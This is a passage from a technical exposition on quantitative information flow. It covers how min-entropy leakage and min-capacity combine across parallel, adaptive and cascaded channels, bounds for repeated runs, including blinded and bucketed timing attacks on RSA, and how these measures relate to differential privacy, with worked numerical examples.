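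Kawamoto and colleagues show that the leakage differs from the sum by at most the logarithm of the largest value of the ratio π₁[x₁]π₂[x₂] / π[x₁, x₂] divided by the smallest. The ratio compares the probability each pair would have if the secrets were independent with its actual probability. For the siblings the ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, so the leakage can differ from the sum by at most 2 bits in either direction. This gives an upper bound of 3.70 bits, much looser than the 1.70 bits from the min-capacities. The theorem also requires that any two values that are possible separately are possible together, so it doesn't cover identical twins whose bits always match and who in effect share one secret.

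### One shared secret

When both channels receive the same secret, each entry of the joint table is C₁[x, y₁] × C₂[x, y₂]. The largest entry in a column is at most the product of the two separate maxima, because one value of x has to serve for both. Summing over all pairs of outputs gives

K(C₁ and C₂ together) ≤ K(C₁) × K(C₂),

so the joint min-capacity is at most the sum of the two. Kawamoto and colleagues credit this bound to Espinoza and Smith (2013), in *Min-entropy as a resource*.

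For two noisy reports of the same bit, the column maxima are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. They sum to 1.8 again, so the min-capacity is still 0.848 bits, compared with a bound of 1.696. The second report never improves the attacker's guess, because the best guess stays the same if the reports agree and is no better than a coin toss if they disagree. A third report could break the tie.

Other pairs of channels reach the bound. If one program prints the first two digits of a four-digit PIN and another prints the last two, each has a min-capacity of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and together they reveal all 13.3 bits. If both print the first two digits, together they reveal only 6.64 bits. Each program's capacity is the same in both cases, so a bound that uses only those capacities must be at least 13.3 bits.

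### When the prior is known

Adding up the leakages under the attacker's actual prior can underestimate the combined leakage. These leakages are usually smaller than the min-capacities. Kawamoto and colleagues show the underestimate with the noisy bit and a prior of 0.1 for 0 and 0.9 for 1.

An attacker who sees no report guesses 1 and is right 90 percent of the time. After one report of 0, the two values are equally likely, so 1 is still a best guess and the leakage is zero. The calculation for two reports is as follows.

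| Reports | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.081 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.729 |

With both reports, the vulnerability is 0.972 and the leakage is log₂ (0.972/0.9) = log₂ 1.08, or about 0.11 bits, although each report alone leaks zero bits. The first report can leave the attacker with a new prior of 50 percent for each value, and under that prior the second report leaks the full 0.848 bits. The zero-bit figure for the second report is calculated from the original prior.

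A correction term repairs the sum. Let π_min be the smallest nonzero prior probability. For any x, the product π[x] C₁[x, y₁] C₂[x, y₂] equals (π[x] C₁[x, y₁]) × (π[x] C₂[x, y₂]) / π[x]. Taking the largest value of each factor and summing over outputs gives

V(π, C₁ and C₂ together) ≤ V(π, C₁) × V(π, C₂) / π_min.

Dividing by V(π) and taking logarithms yields the bound of Kawamoto and colleagues:

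joint leakage ≤ leakage of C₁ + leakage of C₂ + log₂ (V(π) / π_min).

The correction is zero for a uniform prior. In the example it is log₂ 9, so the bound is 0 + 0 + 3.17 bits. This is far too high, since even full disclosure would leak only 0.15 bits, by raising the attacker's chance of guessing the secret from 0.9 to 1. With n channels, the correction applies n − 1 times.

A better bound comes from Américo, Alvim and McIver (2018), in *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*. Their upper bound for two independent channels amounts to

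joint leakage ≤ leakage of C₁ under the prior + min-capacity of C₂,

or the same with the channels swapped, whichever is smaller. It gives 0 + 0.848 bits here. The bound is never worse than the corrected sum, because K(C₂) is at most V(π, C₂) / π_min if one ignores secrets with zero probability. However, it requires the min-capacity of one channel. The corrected sum needs only the prior and the two leakages, which an analyst may have estimated from trial runs without knowing the tables.

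Very unlikely values of the secret make the correction large but hardly affect the true leakage. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore remove them from the prior before applying the bound. If the removed values have total probability ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy), the vulnerability changes by at most ε. In their example, ten copies of a channel receive the same secret, which has three possible values with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. Without the removal, the corrections alone would come to 9 × log₂ 50, about 51 bits. Removing the rarest value reduces the bound to 0.744 bits. The true leakage is 0.132 bits, and the sum of the min-capacities is 4.11 bits. After the same removal, the bound of Américo and colleagues would give about 0.58 bits.

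Mutual information needs no correction. When two independent channels share a secret, their joint mutual information equals the sum of their individual values minus the mutual information between their outputs, so it never exceeds the sum for any prior. With the prior of 0.1 and 0.9, one noisy report carries 0.211 bits and two carry 0.331, less than the sum of 0.422. But because mutual information is an average, it still gives little weight to rare disclosures like those of the jackpot program.

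### Releases that depend on earlier outputs

In the adaptive case, the second channel may depend on the first output as well as on the secret. It then has a separate table for each y₁, with entries p(y₂ | x, y₁), and the sum of the column maxima for the whole system is

Σ_y₁ Σ_y₂ maxₓ p(y₁ | x) p(y₂ | x, y₁).

For each pair of outputs, the maximum of the product is at most the product of the maxima. The whole sum is therefore at most

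Σ_y₁ [maxₓ p(y₁ | x)] × [Σ_y₂ maxₓ p(y₂ | x, y₁)].

The second bracket is K for the second channel's table after y₁. Replacing it by its largest value over all y₁ leaves a product of two numbers, and taking logarithms gives

joint min-capacity ≤ min-capacity of the first channel + min-capacity of the second at its worst y₁.

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, prove this result and extend it to any number of releases. Their proof relies on min-capacity depending only on which secrets are possible, not on how likely each one is. The first output changes the attacker's beliefs, but the second channel's min-capacity bounds its leakage under any beliefs, so min-capacity avoids the failure that occurs under a known prior.

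The bound is exact for the exclusive-or pair. The coin toss y₁ has a min-capacity of zero. Whatever the value of y₁, the table for y₂ has column maxima of 1 and 1, so its min-capacity is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which equals the true leakage.

When the attacker finds a PIN with fourteen yes-or-no questions, each answer has a min-capacity of at most 1 bit whatever came before, so the bound on total leakage is 14 bits, close to the true 13.3. If the attacker has to fix the same fourteen questions in advance, the bound is still 14 bits but the true leakage is 3.9 bits, so the bound is much looser when the attacker doesn't adapt.

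The proof also works when the capacities depend on earlier outputs. If they sum to at most B bits along every possible history, applying the argument from the last release back to the first shows that the total leakage is at most B bits. A filter that adds capacities is therefore valid, like the plain-sum filter for pure differential privacy.

Using the worst y₁ can be very pessimistic. Suppose a system usually publishes nothing, but with probability 0.001, independent of the secret, it announces a fault and prints the user's four-digit PIN. The worst-case bound is 0 + 13.3 bits. The expression before the last step weights each case by its maximum probability and gives 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.999, or 3.46 bits. That is the exact min-capacity, since the attacker's chance of guessing the PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. But when the system does print the PIN, it leaks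 all 13.3 bits. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) studies adaptive composition for a stricter measure that limits the leakage of individual outputs.

Esposito and colleagues apply the adaptive bound to data analysis. An analyst who chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data may find a pattern that is only chance. Suppose any hypothesis chosen without seeing the data would mislead the analyst with probability at most p. If the choice is based on releases with a total min-capacity of k bits, that probability rises to at most 2^k × p. For example, 10 bits can raise a risk of one in a million to at most about one in a thousand, however the analyst used earlier results to plan later analyses.

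To apply such bounds, the analyst needs the min-capacity of each release. Esposito and colleagues calculate it for Laplace noise. If a number lies between a and c and the noise has scale b, the min-capacity is log₂(1 + (c − a)/(2b)). An age between 0 and 100 with noise of scale 10 leaks at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Two such releases leak at most 5.17 bits, even if the analyst chooses the second after seeing the first.

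### Cascades

If C is the first channel of a cascade and D the second, the combined table is the matrix product CD, whose entry at (x, z) is Σ_y C[x, y] D[y, z].

Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, prove that for any prior, a cascade leaks no more than its first channel. An attacker who sees the first channel's output could always run the second channel on it, so seeing only the final output cannot help more. The cascade's leakage can, however, exceed the second channel's leakage under the prior that the first channel induces on its input.

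For example, suppose the secret is a random digit from 0 to 9. The first channel outputs 0 if the digit is 0 and 1 otherwise. The second channel is the noisy bit. It receives a 1 with probability 0.9, so its output leaks nothing about the intermediate bit, as in the example with a known prior, but it does leak something about the digit. If it outputs 0, the attacker guesses 0, and if it outputs 1, the attacker guesses any nonzero digit, say 7. Each case contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the vulnerability, which rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The cascade leaks 0.848 bits, more than the second channel's zero but less than the first channel's 1 bit.

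The two figures differ because they describe different guesses. The intermediate bit is easy to guess without any report, and the digit is hard.

Espinoza and Smith also prove that the min-capacity of a cascade never exceeds that of either channel. The bound for the second channel, D, holds because each cascade entry Σ_y C[x, y] D[y, z] is a weighted average of the entries in column z of D and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Summing these column maxima over z gives K(D) as an upper limit for the cascade. In the digit example, the cascade leaks exactly the noisy bit's min-capacity.

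A chain of noisy steps can leak much less than either limit. If ten people in turn pass on a bit, each with a 10 percent chance of flipping it, the last report is correct with probability (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 0.554, so the chain's min-capacity is only 0.147 bits.

Ando and Guttman (2015), in *Composable Bounds on Information Flow from Distribution Differences*, explain more generally why the two channels behave differently. They measure leakage by comparing the attacker's beliefs before and after an observation. If the comparison is convex, meaning that mixing two sets of later beliefs never gives a difference larger than the average of their separate differences, the cascade leaks no more than its first channel. If the leakage measure is also symmetric between secret and output, the cascade leaks no more than its second channel either. Min-entropy leakage lacks this symmetry, unlike mutual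 information. (Ando and Guttman use another definition of min-entropy leakage, which averages logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average.) They apply the first bound to networks. If every path from a secret to an observer passes through a certain set of links, the observer can learn no more about the secret than those links leak.

The capacity bound also covers secrets that the system never processes. For example, a report about one person may reveal something about a relative. The correlation between the relative's secret and the person's record acts as a first channel, which forms a cascade with the reporting channel. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the leakage about the relative is at most the capacity of the reporting channel, however strong the correlation is.

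### Replacing one component

Replacing a component with one that leaks no more can make the whole system leak more. Suppose there are three equally likely secrets, a, b and c. One test reveals whether the secret is a, and another reveals whether it is c. Each raises vulnerability from 1/3 to 2/3, a leakage of 1 bit. Running the first test twice still leaks 1 bit. If the second test replaces one of the copies, the two results together identify the secret, and the leakage rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Américo and colleagues prove that a replacement in this arrangement cannot increase the system's leakage for a given attacker goal if, for that goal, the new component leaks no more than the old one under every prior.

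Even that condition is too weak when a system chooses secretly between components. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin and reports either a secret bit or its opposite, without showing the coin. The report is random and leaks nothing. Replacing the component that reports the opposite with one that always outputs 0 makes the system leak, even though the old component reveals the whole bit on its own and the new one reveals nothing. A report of 1 is now possible only if the bit is 1. The column maxima are 1 and 0.5, so the system leaks log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits.

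The old component hid the output of the other one. Américo and colleagues call this arrangement hidden choice and prove that such failures can occur for any probability of choosing each component. If the observer can see which component ran, there is no such interference, and the posterior vulnerability is exactly the weighted average of the components' vulnerabilities. That average is also an upper limit on the posterior vulnerability under hidden choice.

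### Attackers who value partial guesses

Gain functions let the theory cover attackers who value partly correct guesses. If guess w earns g(w, x) when the secret is x, the attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, so

V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π[x] g(w, x), and
V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σₓ π[x] C[x, y] g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log₂ (V_g(π, C) / V_g(π)). If g is 1 when the guess is the exact secret and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage. A guess can also be a set of k values, with a gain of 1 if the set contains the secret. This models an attacker with k tries.

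The "miracle" theorem, which bounds g-leakage by min-capacity, has a short proof. If all gains are nonnegative, replacing each C[x, y] in the formula for V_g(π, C) with the largest entry in its column cannot lower the sum. The column maximum then factors out of the inner sum, leaving V_g(π) × K(C). The same step works for the joint table of several channels, so every bound on joint min-capacity, including the adaptive one, also limits g-leakage.

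The theorem fails when gains can be negative. Suppose an attacker gains 1 for guessing a bit correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. If one value has probability 0.51, the attacker's expected gain without a report is 0.02. With a noisy report that is correct with probability 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is a 40-fold increase, or 5.3 bits of leakage, which exceeds the noisy bit's min-capacity of 0.848 bits.

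Leakages under a known prior still add exactly for separate, independent secrets if the joint gain is the product of the separate gains. With other joint gains, they may not add. For example, if an attacker wants either of two independent 10-bit passwords, revealing one leaks 10 bits, and revealing both still leaks only 10.

The attacker may also want something other than the secret. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) consider any function of the secret, possibly randomised, and define maximal leakage as the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing the function's value. For finite channels, this equals the min-capacity if every secret has nonzero probability. Maximal leakage is the same if the attacker chooses the function only after seeing the output.

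The digit example shows how a skewed prior can make this matter. The digit is a randomised function of the intermediate bit, because one can generate it by taking 0 if the bit is 0 and drawing one of the other nine digits if the bit is 1. The noisy report leaks nothing to an attacker who wants the bit, but 0.848 bits to one who wants the digit. A designer who relies on zero leakage under a known prior therefore also needs to know what the attacker wants.

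Because leakage is a ratio, it can also be the same for attacks that differ greatly in seriousness. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that reveals the 10-bit password of one user chosen at random from 1,000. For an attacker who wants the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For one who wants any single password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases. They therefore also study the difference between the prior and posterior vulnerabilities, which allows negative gains and can represent an attacker's profit in money.

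### Tests on random channels and Crowds

Kawamoto and colleagues tested their bounds on randomly generated channels with ten secrets and ten outputs. The rows of each channel differed from the uniform distribution by at most 0.1 in total. They composed six copies of each channel with a shared secret, under priors that made some secrets very unlikely. After removing unlikely secrets, the average upper bound was 1.699 bits when the analyst knew the channel and 1.701 bits when the analyst knew only the leakage of each copy. The maximum possible leakage for ten secrets is 3.32 bits.

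The result depends heavily on how much probability the analyst removes. In the test with unknown tables, setting ε = 0.2 produced useless bounds that exceeded the 3.32-bit maximum. The gap between the upper and lower bounds also widened as the number of channels grew. Kawamoto and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the best ε.

The bounds are quick to calculate. The time needed grows only linearly with the number of channels, and the calculation for 100 channels, each with 100 secrets and 100 outputs, took under two seconds.

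The other test used the Crowds anonymity protocol, in which the sender passes a message to a randomly chosen user. Each recipient then forwards it to another random user with probability 0.7 and otherwise delivers it to the server. An attacker who controls a user sees who handed over the message, but that person may only have been forwarding it. Kawamoto and colleagues simulated a mobile network of 25 users, one of them corrupt, in which any two users had a 40 percent chance of being connected. When users move, routes break and the sender has to run the protocol again with the same secret.

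They calculated the table for a single run with a model checker, a program that explores all of a system's possible states. The attacker was allowed two guesses at the sender. The joint table was already too large to use at five runs, but the composition theorems gave bounds for up to nine runs, both for a fixed network and for networks that changed every two or three runs. With two guesses among about 25 equally likely senders, the leakage cannot exceed about 3.6 bits, so a bound is informative only if it is below that. In this case, the general g-leakage bound adds a 1-bit correction for each extra run. The sum of the min-capacities also bounds the leakage to an attacker with two guesses, and it needs no correction.

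Américo and colleagues extend the analysis of a single run to networks where users choose forwarders with unequal probabilities. A message can in principle travel forever, so they calculate the leakage from the first m + 1 rounds and bound the rest. If each user picks a corrupt forwarder with probability q and an honest recipient delivers the message with probability p, the remaining rounds change the vulnerability by at most (1 − q)^(m+1) × (1 − p)^m. With q = 0.04 and p = 0.3, which roughly matches the simulated network, the change is below 0.0004 when m = 20.

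## Repeated observations through the same noisy channel

The sum of several channels' min-capacities is an upper bound on what they can leak together about a shared secret, but the bound is very loose when an observer sees the same channel many times. Suppose a channel with two outputs, 0 and 1, runs 1,000 times on one fixed secret, with fresh randomness each time. Each run has a min-capacity of at most 1 bit, so the sum can be as high as 1,000 bits. Together, the runs can leak at most about 5.3 bits, however many values the secret can take.

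### Counting the outputs

Suppose a given secret makes the channel output 1 with probability p. Any particular sequence of n outputs with k ones then has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Given k, all orders are equally likely whatever the secret is, so the order adds no information about the secret, and the count k leaks as much as the whole sequence.

This already gives a much better bound. There are n + 1 possible counts, and no column maximum exceeds 1, so the min-capacity is at most log₂(n + 1), or 9.97 bits for 1,000 runs.

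That bound is still too high, because a column maximum of 1 would need a secret that always produces exactly k ones. With independent runs, this is possible only if k is 0 or n. In general, the probability of k ones is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place the ones. For a fixed k, this is largest at p = k/n. Even if the possible secrets covered every value of p, the column maximum for k could not exceed the value at that point, so

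min-capacity of n runs ≤ log₂ Σₖ C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k),

where k runs from 0 to n and 0⁰ counts as 1. For three runs the terms are 1, 4/9, 4/9 and 1, which sum to 2.89, so the bound is 1.53 bits.

For large n, each middle term is about 1/√(2πnq(1 − q)) by Stirling's approximation for factorials, where q = k/n. The terms add up to roughly √(πn/2), so the bound is about ½ log₂ n + 0.33 bits. Quadrupling n adds only one bit because the count fluctuates by order √n. An observer therefore can't distinguish two secrets whose values of p differ by much less than 1/√n, which leaves only about √n distinguishable levels of p.

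No smaller bound holds for all two-output channels. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the channel outputs 1 with probability equal to the secret divided by 1,000. Every column then reaches its largest possible value, and 1,000 runs leak 5.33 of the secret's 9.97 bits, which is exactly the bound.

Smith and Smith (2017), in *Tight Bounds on Information Leakage from Repeated Independent Runs*, study this problem for channels with any number of outputs. With b outputs, the observer needs the count of each one, and the sum runs over all combinations of counts. If S_b is that sum for n runs, then S₁ = 1, S₂ is the sum above, and the rest follow from

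S_(b+2) = S_(b+1) + (n/b) × S_b.

The table compares three bounds for 1,000 runs, in bits.

| Outputs | Plain sum | Number of count combinations | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 1,585 | 18.9 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2,322 | 35.3 | 18.5 |

These bounds apply only when every run uses the same channel. Fourteen runs of a single two-output channel can leak at most 2.4 bits. The fourteen yes-or-no questions that find a PIN leak 13.3 bits because each question is a different channel and the order of the answers matters.

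### Timing attacks on cryptography

Smith and Smith mainly wanted to analyse timing attacks. *Timing attacks on blinded and bucketed cryptography* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who tries to discover the key by timing many cryptographic operations. In the 1990s, Paul Kocher showed that such attacks work against RSA, a widely used public-key cryptosystem. To decrypt a message, RSA raises it to a secret power, and the time this takes depends on both the message and the secret exponent. An attacker who chooses the messages can therefore learn about the exponent.

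Two countermeasures turn this attack into repeated runs of one small channel. With blinding, the device first combines each message with a fresh random value, so it does the slow calculation on a number that the attacker neither knows nor controls. For a fixed key, the running times are then independent draws from the same distribution. With bucketing, the device delays each reply until the next of a few fixed times. With five such times, the channel has five outputs, and 1,000 decryptions leak at most 18.5 bits of the key. Simply adding the bounds for the individual runs gives 2,322 bits, which would not rule out full disclosure of a 1,024-bit key.

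Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, had earlier bounded the min-entropy leakage of blinded cryptosystems. They also proved that a semantically secure public-key cryptosystem (one where an efficient attacker learns nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form) remains semantically secure under timing attacks when the device uses both blinding and bucketing.

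Such a result is necessary because min-capacity assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could work out an RSA private key from the public key without any timings. Counting also gives a bound for realistic attackers, whose computing power is limited. Suppose there are two buckets, fast and slow, and an attacker who can't measure the timings invents them by picking a number of slow replies at random from 0 to n and shuffling them among the fast ones. A sequence with k slow replies has a true probability of at most 1/C(n, k), because all such sequences are equally likely. The attacker invents it with probability 1/((n + 1) × C(n, k)). An attack that finds the key with probability s using real timings therefore succeeds with probability at least s/(n + 1) using invented ones. If no efficient attack without timings has more than a negligible chance, 1,000 timings can raise that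 chance by a factor of at most 1,001.

Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, consider RSA with blinding but no bucketing. At each step, the algorithm squares a number, and also does a multiplication if the current bit of the exponent is 1. They assume that, for any message, the total time depends only on how many bits of the exponent are 1. A 1,024-bit exponent can have from 0 to 1,024 ones, so the channel has at most 1,025 different rows. Keys with identical rows are indistinguishable however many timings the attacker collects, so the leakage cannot exceed log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits.

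That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If the positions of the ones also affect the distribution of times, the channel can have far more distinct rows, which raises the ceiling. The bounds for bucketed systems don't rely on any such assumption, but they grow with the number of runs. With two buckets, the bound passes 10 bits after about 668,000 decryptions.

Both analyses require the runs to be independent once the key is fixed. In a talk on timing attacks against RSA, Kario (2025) reported that measured times were not independent even for a simple server that reads a number, counts down that many cycles and replies. This is harmless if the dependence comes only from network delays unrelated to the key, because the measurements are then post-processing of the server's actual reply times. But if one decryption affects the server's speed during the next, the order of the times may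 carry information and the counting argument fails. Bucketing software may also send replies late by small, varying amounts. If those delays depend on the key, the channel has more than b outputs.

### How fast the leakage approaches its ceiling

The two-output bound grows without limit because it allows for any number of possible secrets. For a particular channel with finitely many secrets, the leakage levels off. Boreale and colleagues group secrets that have identical rows. After enough runs, the attacker almost certainly knows the right group and can do no better than guess its most likely member. The chance of success therefore approaches the sum of the prior probabilities of each group's most likely member. If all secrets are equally likely, the leakage approaches the logarithm of the number of distinct rows. A channel that satisfies noninterference has only one distinct row, so this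 limit is zero.

The attacker's success approaches its limit exponentially fast. For a channel with b outputs and equally likely secrets, Boreale and colleagues prove that the chance of success after n runs is at least

limit × (1 − (n + 1)^b × 2^(−cn)),

where c is a positive constant that depends on the two closest distinct rows. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, any c below δ²/(8 ln 2) works when the likeliest members of all the groups have equal probability. For other priors, c must be below δ²/(16 ln 2) and the bound may start to hold only after some number of runs.

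Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, find the exact long-run rate. They call the plain sum a "weak" composition theorem, since it generally tends to infinity while the true leakage stays bounded. Their rate is the Chernoff information between the two rows that are hardest to tell apart. For rows P and Q, this is

−log₂ min_λ Σ_y P(y)^λ Q(y)^(1−λ),

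where λ ranges from 0 to 1. It is zero if the rows are identical and infinite if they have no possible output in common. The distance from the ceiling shrinks at this exponential rate whether one measures leakage by mutual information, min-capacity or any of a family of measures between them, although the ceilings themselves can differ.

For the noisy bit, the sum is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. In the long run, each further report multiplies the remaining distance from 1 bit by about 0.6. The bit with ε = 0.1 is much noisier and is correct with probability 0.525. Its factor is 0.99875, so halving the distance takes about 555 reports.

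These rates describe large n and can be a poor guide to how many runs an attacker needs. Wu and colleagues report that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate n. The bound of Boreale and colleagues can also overstate the number of runs needed. Their example is the Crowds anonymity protocol with 20 honest users and 5 corrupt ones, restricted to runs in which a corrupt user receives the message from an honest one. That honest user is the true sender with probability 0.468, and each of the other 19 with probability 0.028. Their bound guarantees an error below 1 percent after 1,000 runs with the same sender. But comparing the true sender directly with each of the other 19 shows that the error is at most 19 × 0.733ⁿ, where 0.733 is the sum in the Chernoff formula at λ = ½. This is below 1 percent after 25 runs.

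A rare secret can also make the overall rate misleading. Boreale and colleagues describe a program whose secret has four possible values, two of which each have a probability of one in a billion. One of the rare values has nearly the same row as a common value, with output probabilities that differ by 0.00001. Telling those two apart takes about a hundred billion runs, so the attacker's error approaches its limit of one in a billion very slowly. But an attacker who ignores the rare value gets close to an error of two in a billion after 350 runs.

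In *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon extend the Chernoff rate to a general class of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and g-leakage. They also study measures that assign a leakage to each output, and this leakage can fall as the observer sees more. In their example, half of the people in a survey have a criminal record, and each published answer is false with probability 1/6. An observer who sees a single "no" is 83 percent sure that the person has no record, but one who then sees an independent "yes" is back at 50 percent. However, an extra observation never reduces the observer's chance of guessing correctly, averaged over all possible answers.

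### Why ε keeps growing

Three reports of the noisy bit already show the contrast with differential privacy. If both values are equally likely, the attacker's best guess is the majority value. At least two of the three reports are correct with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. This is 1.944 times the initial chance of 0.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.944, or 0.96 bits, whereas the total ε is 3 × ln 9, or 6.59.

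| Reports | Chance of guessing the bit | Min-capacity (bits) | Sum of min-capacities (bits) | Two-output bound (bits) | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.848 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.959 | 2.54 | 1.53 | 6.59 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.988 | 4.24 | 1.81 | 10.99 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.999 | 7.63 | 2.16 | 19.78 |

The min-capacity cannot exceed 1 bit, because a 50 percent chance of guessing the secret can at most double. Privacy loss has no such limit. Taylor and colleagues point out that differential privacy bounds a ratio of probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large whatever the distribution of the secret, while a leakage measure cannot exceed the information in the secret. Each matching report of the noisy bit multiplies the ratio by 9, so nine reports of 0 bring it to about 387 million.

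The two results are consistent. At ε = 6.59, the cap that ε places on the min-capacity of a one-bit secret is 0.998 bits, just above the true value of 0.959. As ε grows, the cap approaches 1 bit but never reaches it. Once the attacker is nearly certain, further reports hardly change the chance of a correct guess, but they continue to multiply the odds. The average privacy loss is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, per report, so the total grows without limit in typical runs too, not only in unlikely runs of identical reports.

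The larger odds matter to an observer who starts out nearly certain of the opposite answer. Suppose the observer starts with odds of a million to one against the bit being 1. After six reports of 1, the odds are still about 1.9 to 1 against, and a seventh makes them about 4.8 to 1 in favour. For an observer with no initial preference, the same seventh report would raise the chance of a correct guess by only about two in a million.

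Wu and colleagues also note that their result requires a known channel and identical, independent runs, while composition theorems for differential privacy assume only a privacy level for each release. Those theorems must therefore hold for the worst channels at those levels. For the noisy bit, however, knowing the channel would not stop ε from growing, because its channel is already the worst case for its privacy level.

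## What each total protects and what it misses

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private algorithm as a channel from the data to the result of the analysis. The algorithm's ε limits the channel's min-capacity. The reverse does not hold, because a channel can leak very few bits and still have no finite ε.

### From ε to bits

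Suppose that any two values of the secret satisfy the ε condition, as the two values of the noisy bit do. Pick any row x₀ of the channel's table. No entry in column y can exceed e^ε × C[x₀, y], so the largest entry in that column can't either. The entries of row x₀ sum to 1, so the column maxima sum to at most e^ε. Taking logarithms gives

min-capacity ≤ ε log₂ e, or about 1.44ε bits.

For the noisy bit, ε is ln 9, so the bound on leakage is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The actual leakage is 0.848 bits, and a one-bit secret can never leak more than 1 bit.

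The bound is loose because the argument uses only one row. Let the secret have v possible values, and let m be the largest entry in some column. The other v − 1 entries are at least m/e^ε each, so the column sums to at least m(1 + (v − 1)/e^ε). All the columns together sum to v, because each of the v rows sums to 1. The column maxima therefore sum to at most

v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε).

For v = 2, the logarithm of this is the earlier cap for a one-bit secret, and the noisy bit reaches that cap. With 1,000 possible values and the noisy bit's ε, the bound is 3.16 bits, so the simple conversion is nearly right for secrets with many values.

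*On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2015) uses this bound to limit what a release reveals about one person to an attacker who already knows everyone else's data. Its example is a medical database in which each person has a disease, does not have it, or is absent. At ε = 1.35, the simple conversion limits the leakage about one person to 1.95 bits, and the sharper bound limits it to roughly 0.98 bits.

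When the secret is the whole database, the ε condition covers only databases that differ in one person's data. By group privacy, two databases that differ in all u people's data can have entries that differ by a factor of e^(uε), so the simple conversion gives uε log₂ e bits. The column argument again does better. For any database, C(u, d) × (v − 1)^d others differ from it in exactly d people's data, and each of their entries is at least m/e^(dε). By the binomial theorem, the column sums to at least m(1 + (v − 1)/e^ε)^u. All the columns together sum to v^u, so

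min-capacity ≤ u log₂ (v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)).

This bound is u times the bound for one person. A release reaches the larger bound if each person's value goes through a separate noisy channel, because min-capacities add exactly for separate secrets.

Barthe and Köpf first studied this question for whole databases, considering only whether each person is present or absent (v = 2). They showed that a leakage of u log₂ (2e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) is possible, but their upper bound was higher. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no ε-differentially private release can leak more than the amount Barthe and Köpf had shown to be possible, and extended the result to any number of values.

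The table compares the bounds for 100 people with one bit each, in bits.

| ε | Simple conversion | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 144 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 721 | 99.0 |

At ε = 5, an attacker who starts with no information could have about a 51 percent chance of guessing all 100 bits correctly. Alvim and colleagues use this case to warn against such a large ε. A release with few possible outputs leaks less. For a single yes-or-no answer about these 100 people, their bound at ε = 0.01 falls from 0.72 to 0.55 bits, and it stays below 1 bit at any ε.

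### Publishing one record at random

Low leakage does not imply a small ε. Suppose a system holds one bit for each of n people, picks one person at random, and publishes that person's name and bit. The output "person i, 1" has probability 1/n if that person's bit is 1, and cannot occur if it is 0. There are 2n possible outputs, each with a column maximum of 1/n, so the maxima sum to 2 and the min-capacity is 1 bit for any n.

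No finite ε bounds this system's privacy loss, because changing one person's bit makes a possible output impossible. Each run also fully exposes one person. After 1,000 runs on a database of 1,000 people, the system has exposed about 632 of them on average.

The leakage about any particular person is small because it is averaged over all runs. With 1,000 people and even odds on each bit, the attacker's chance of guessing a given person's bit rises from 50 to 50.05 percent, since the system picks somebody else in 999 runs out of 1,000. This average obscures the harm to the person the system does pick. The additive allowance δ can obscure it too. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ has to be far below 1/n to rule out such a system. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, warn that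 a definition that limits only the total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability) fails completely to protect privacy. For this system, the distance between the output distributions on neighbouring databases is 1/n.

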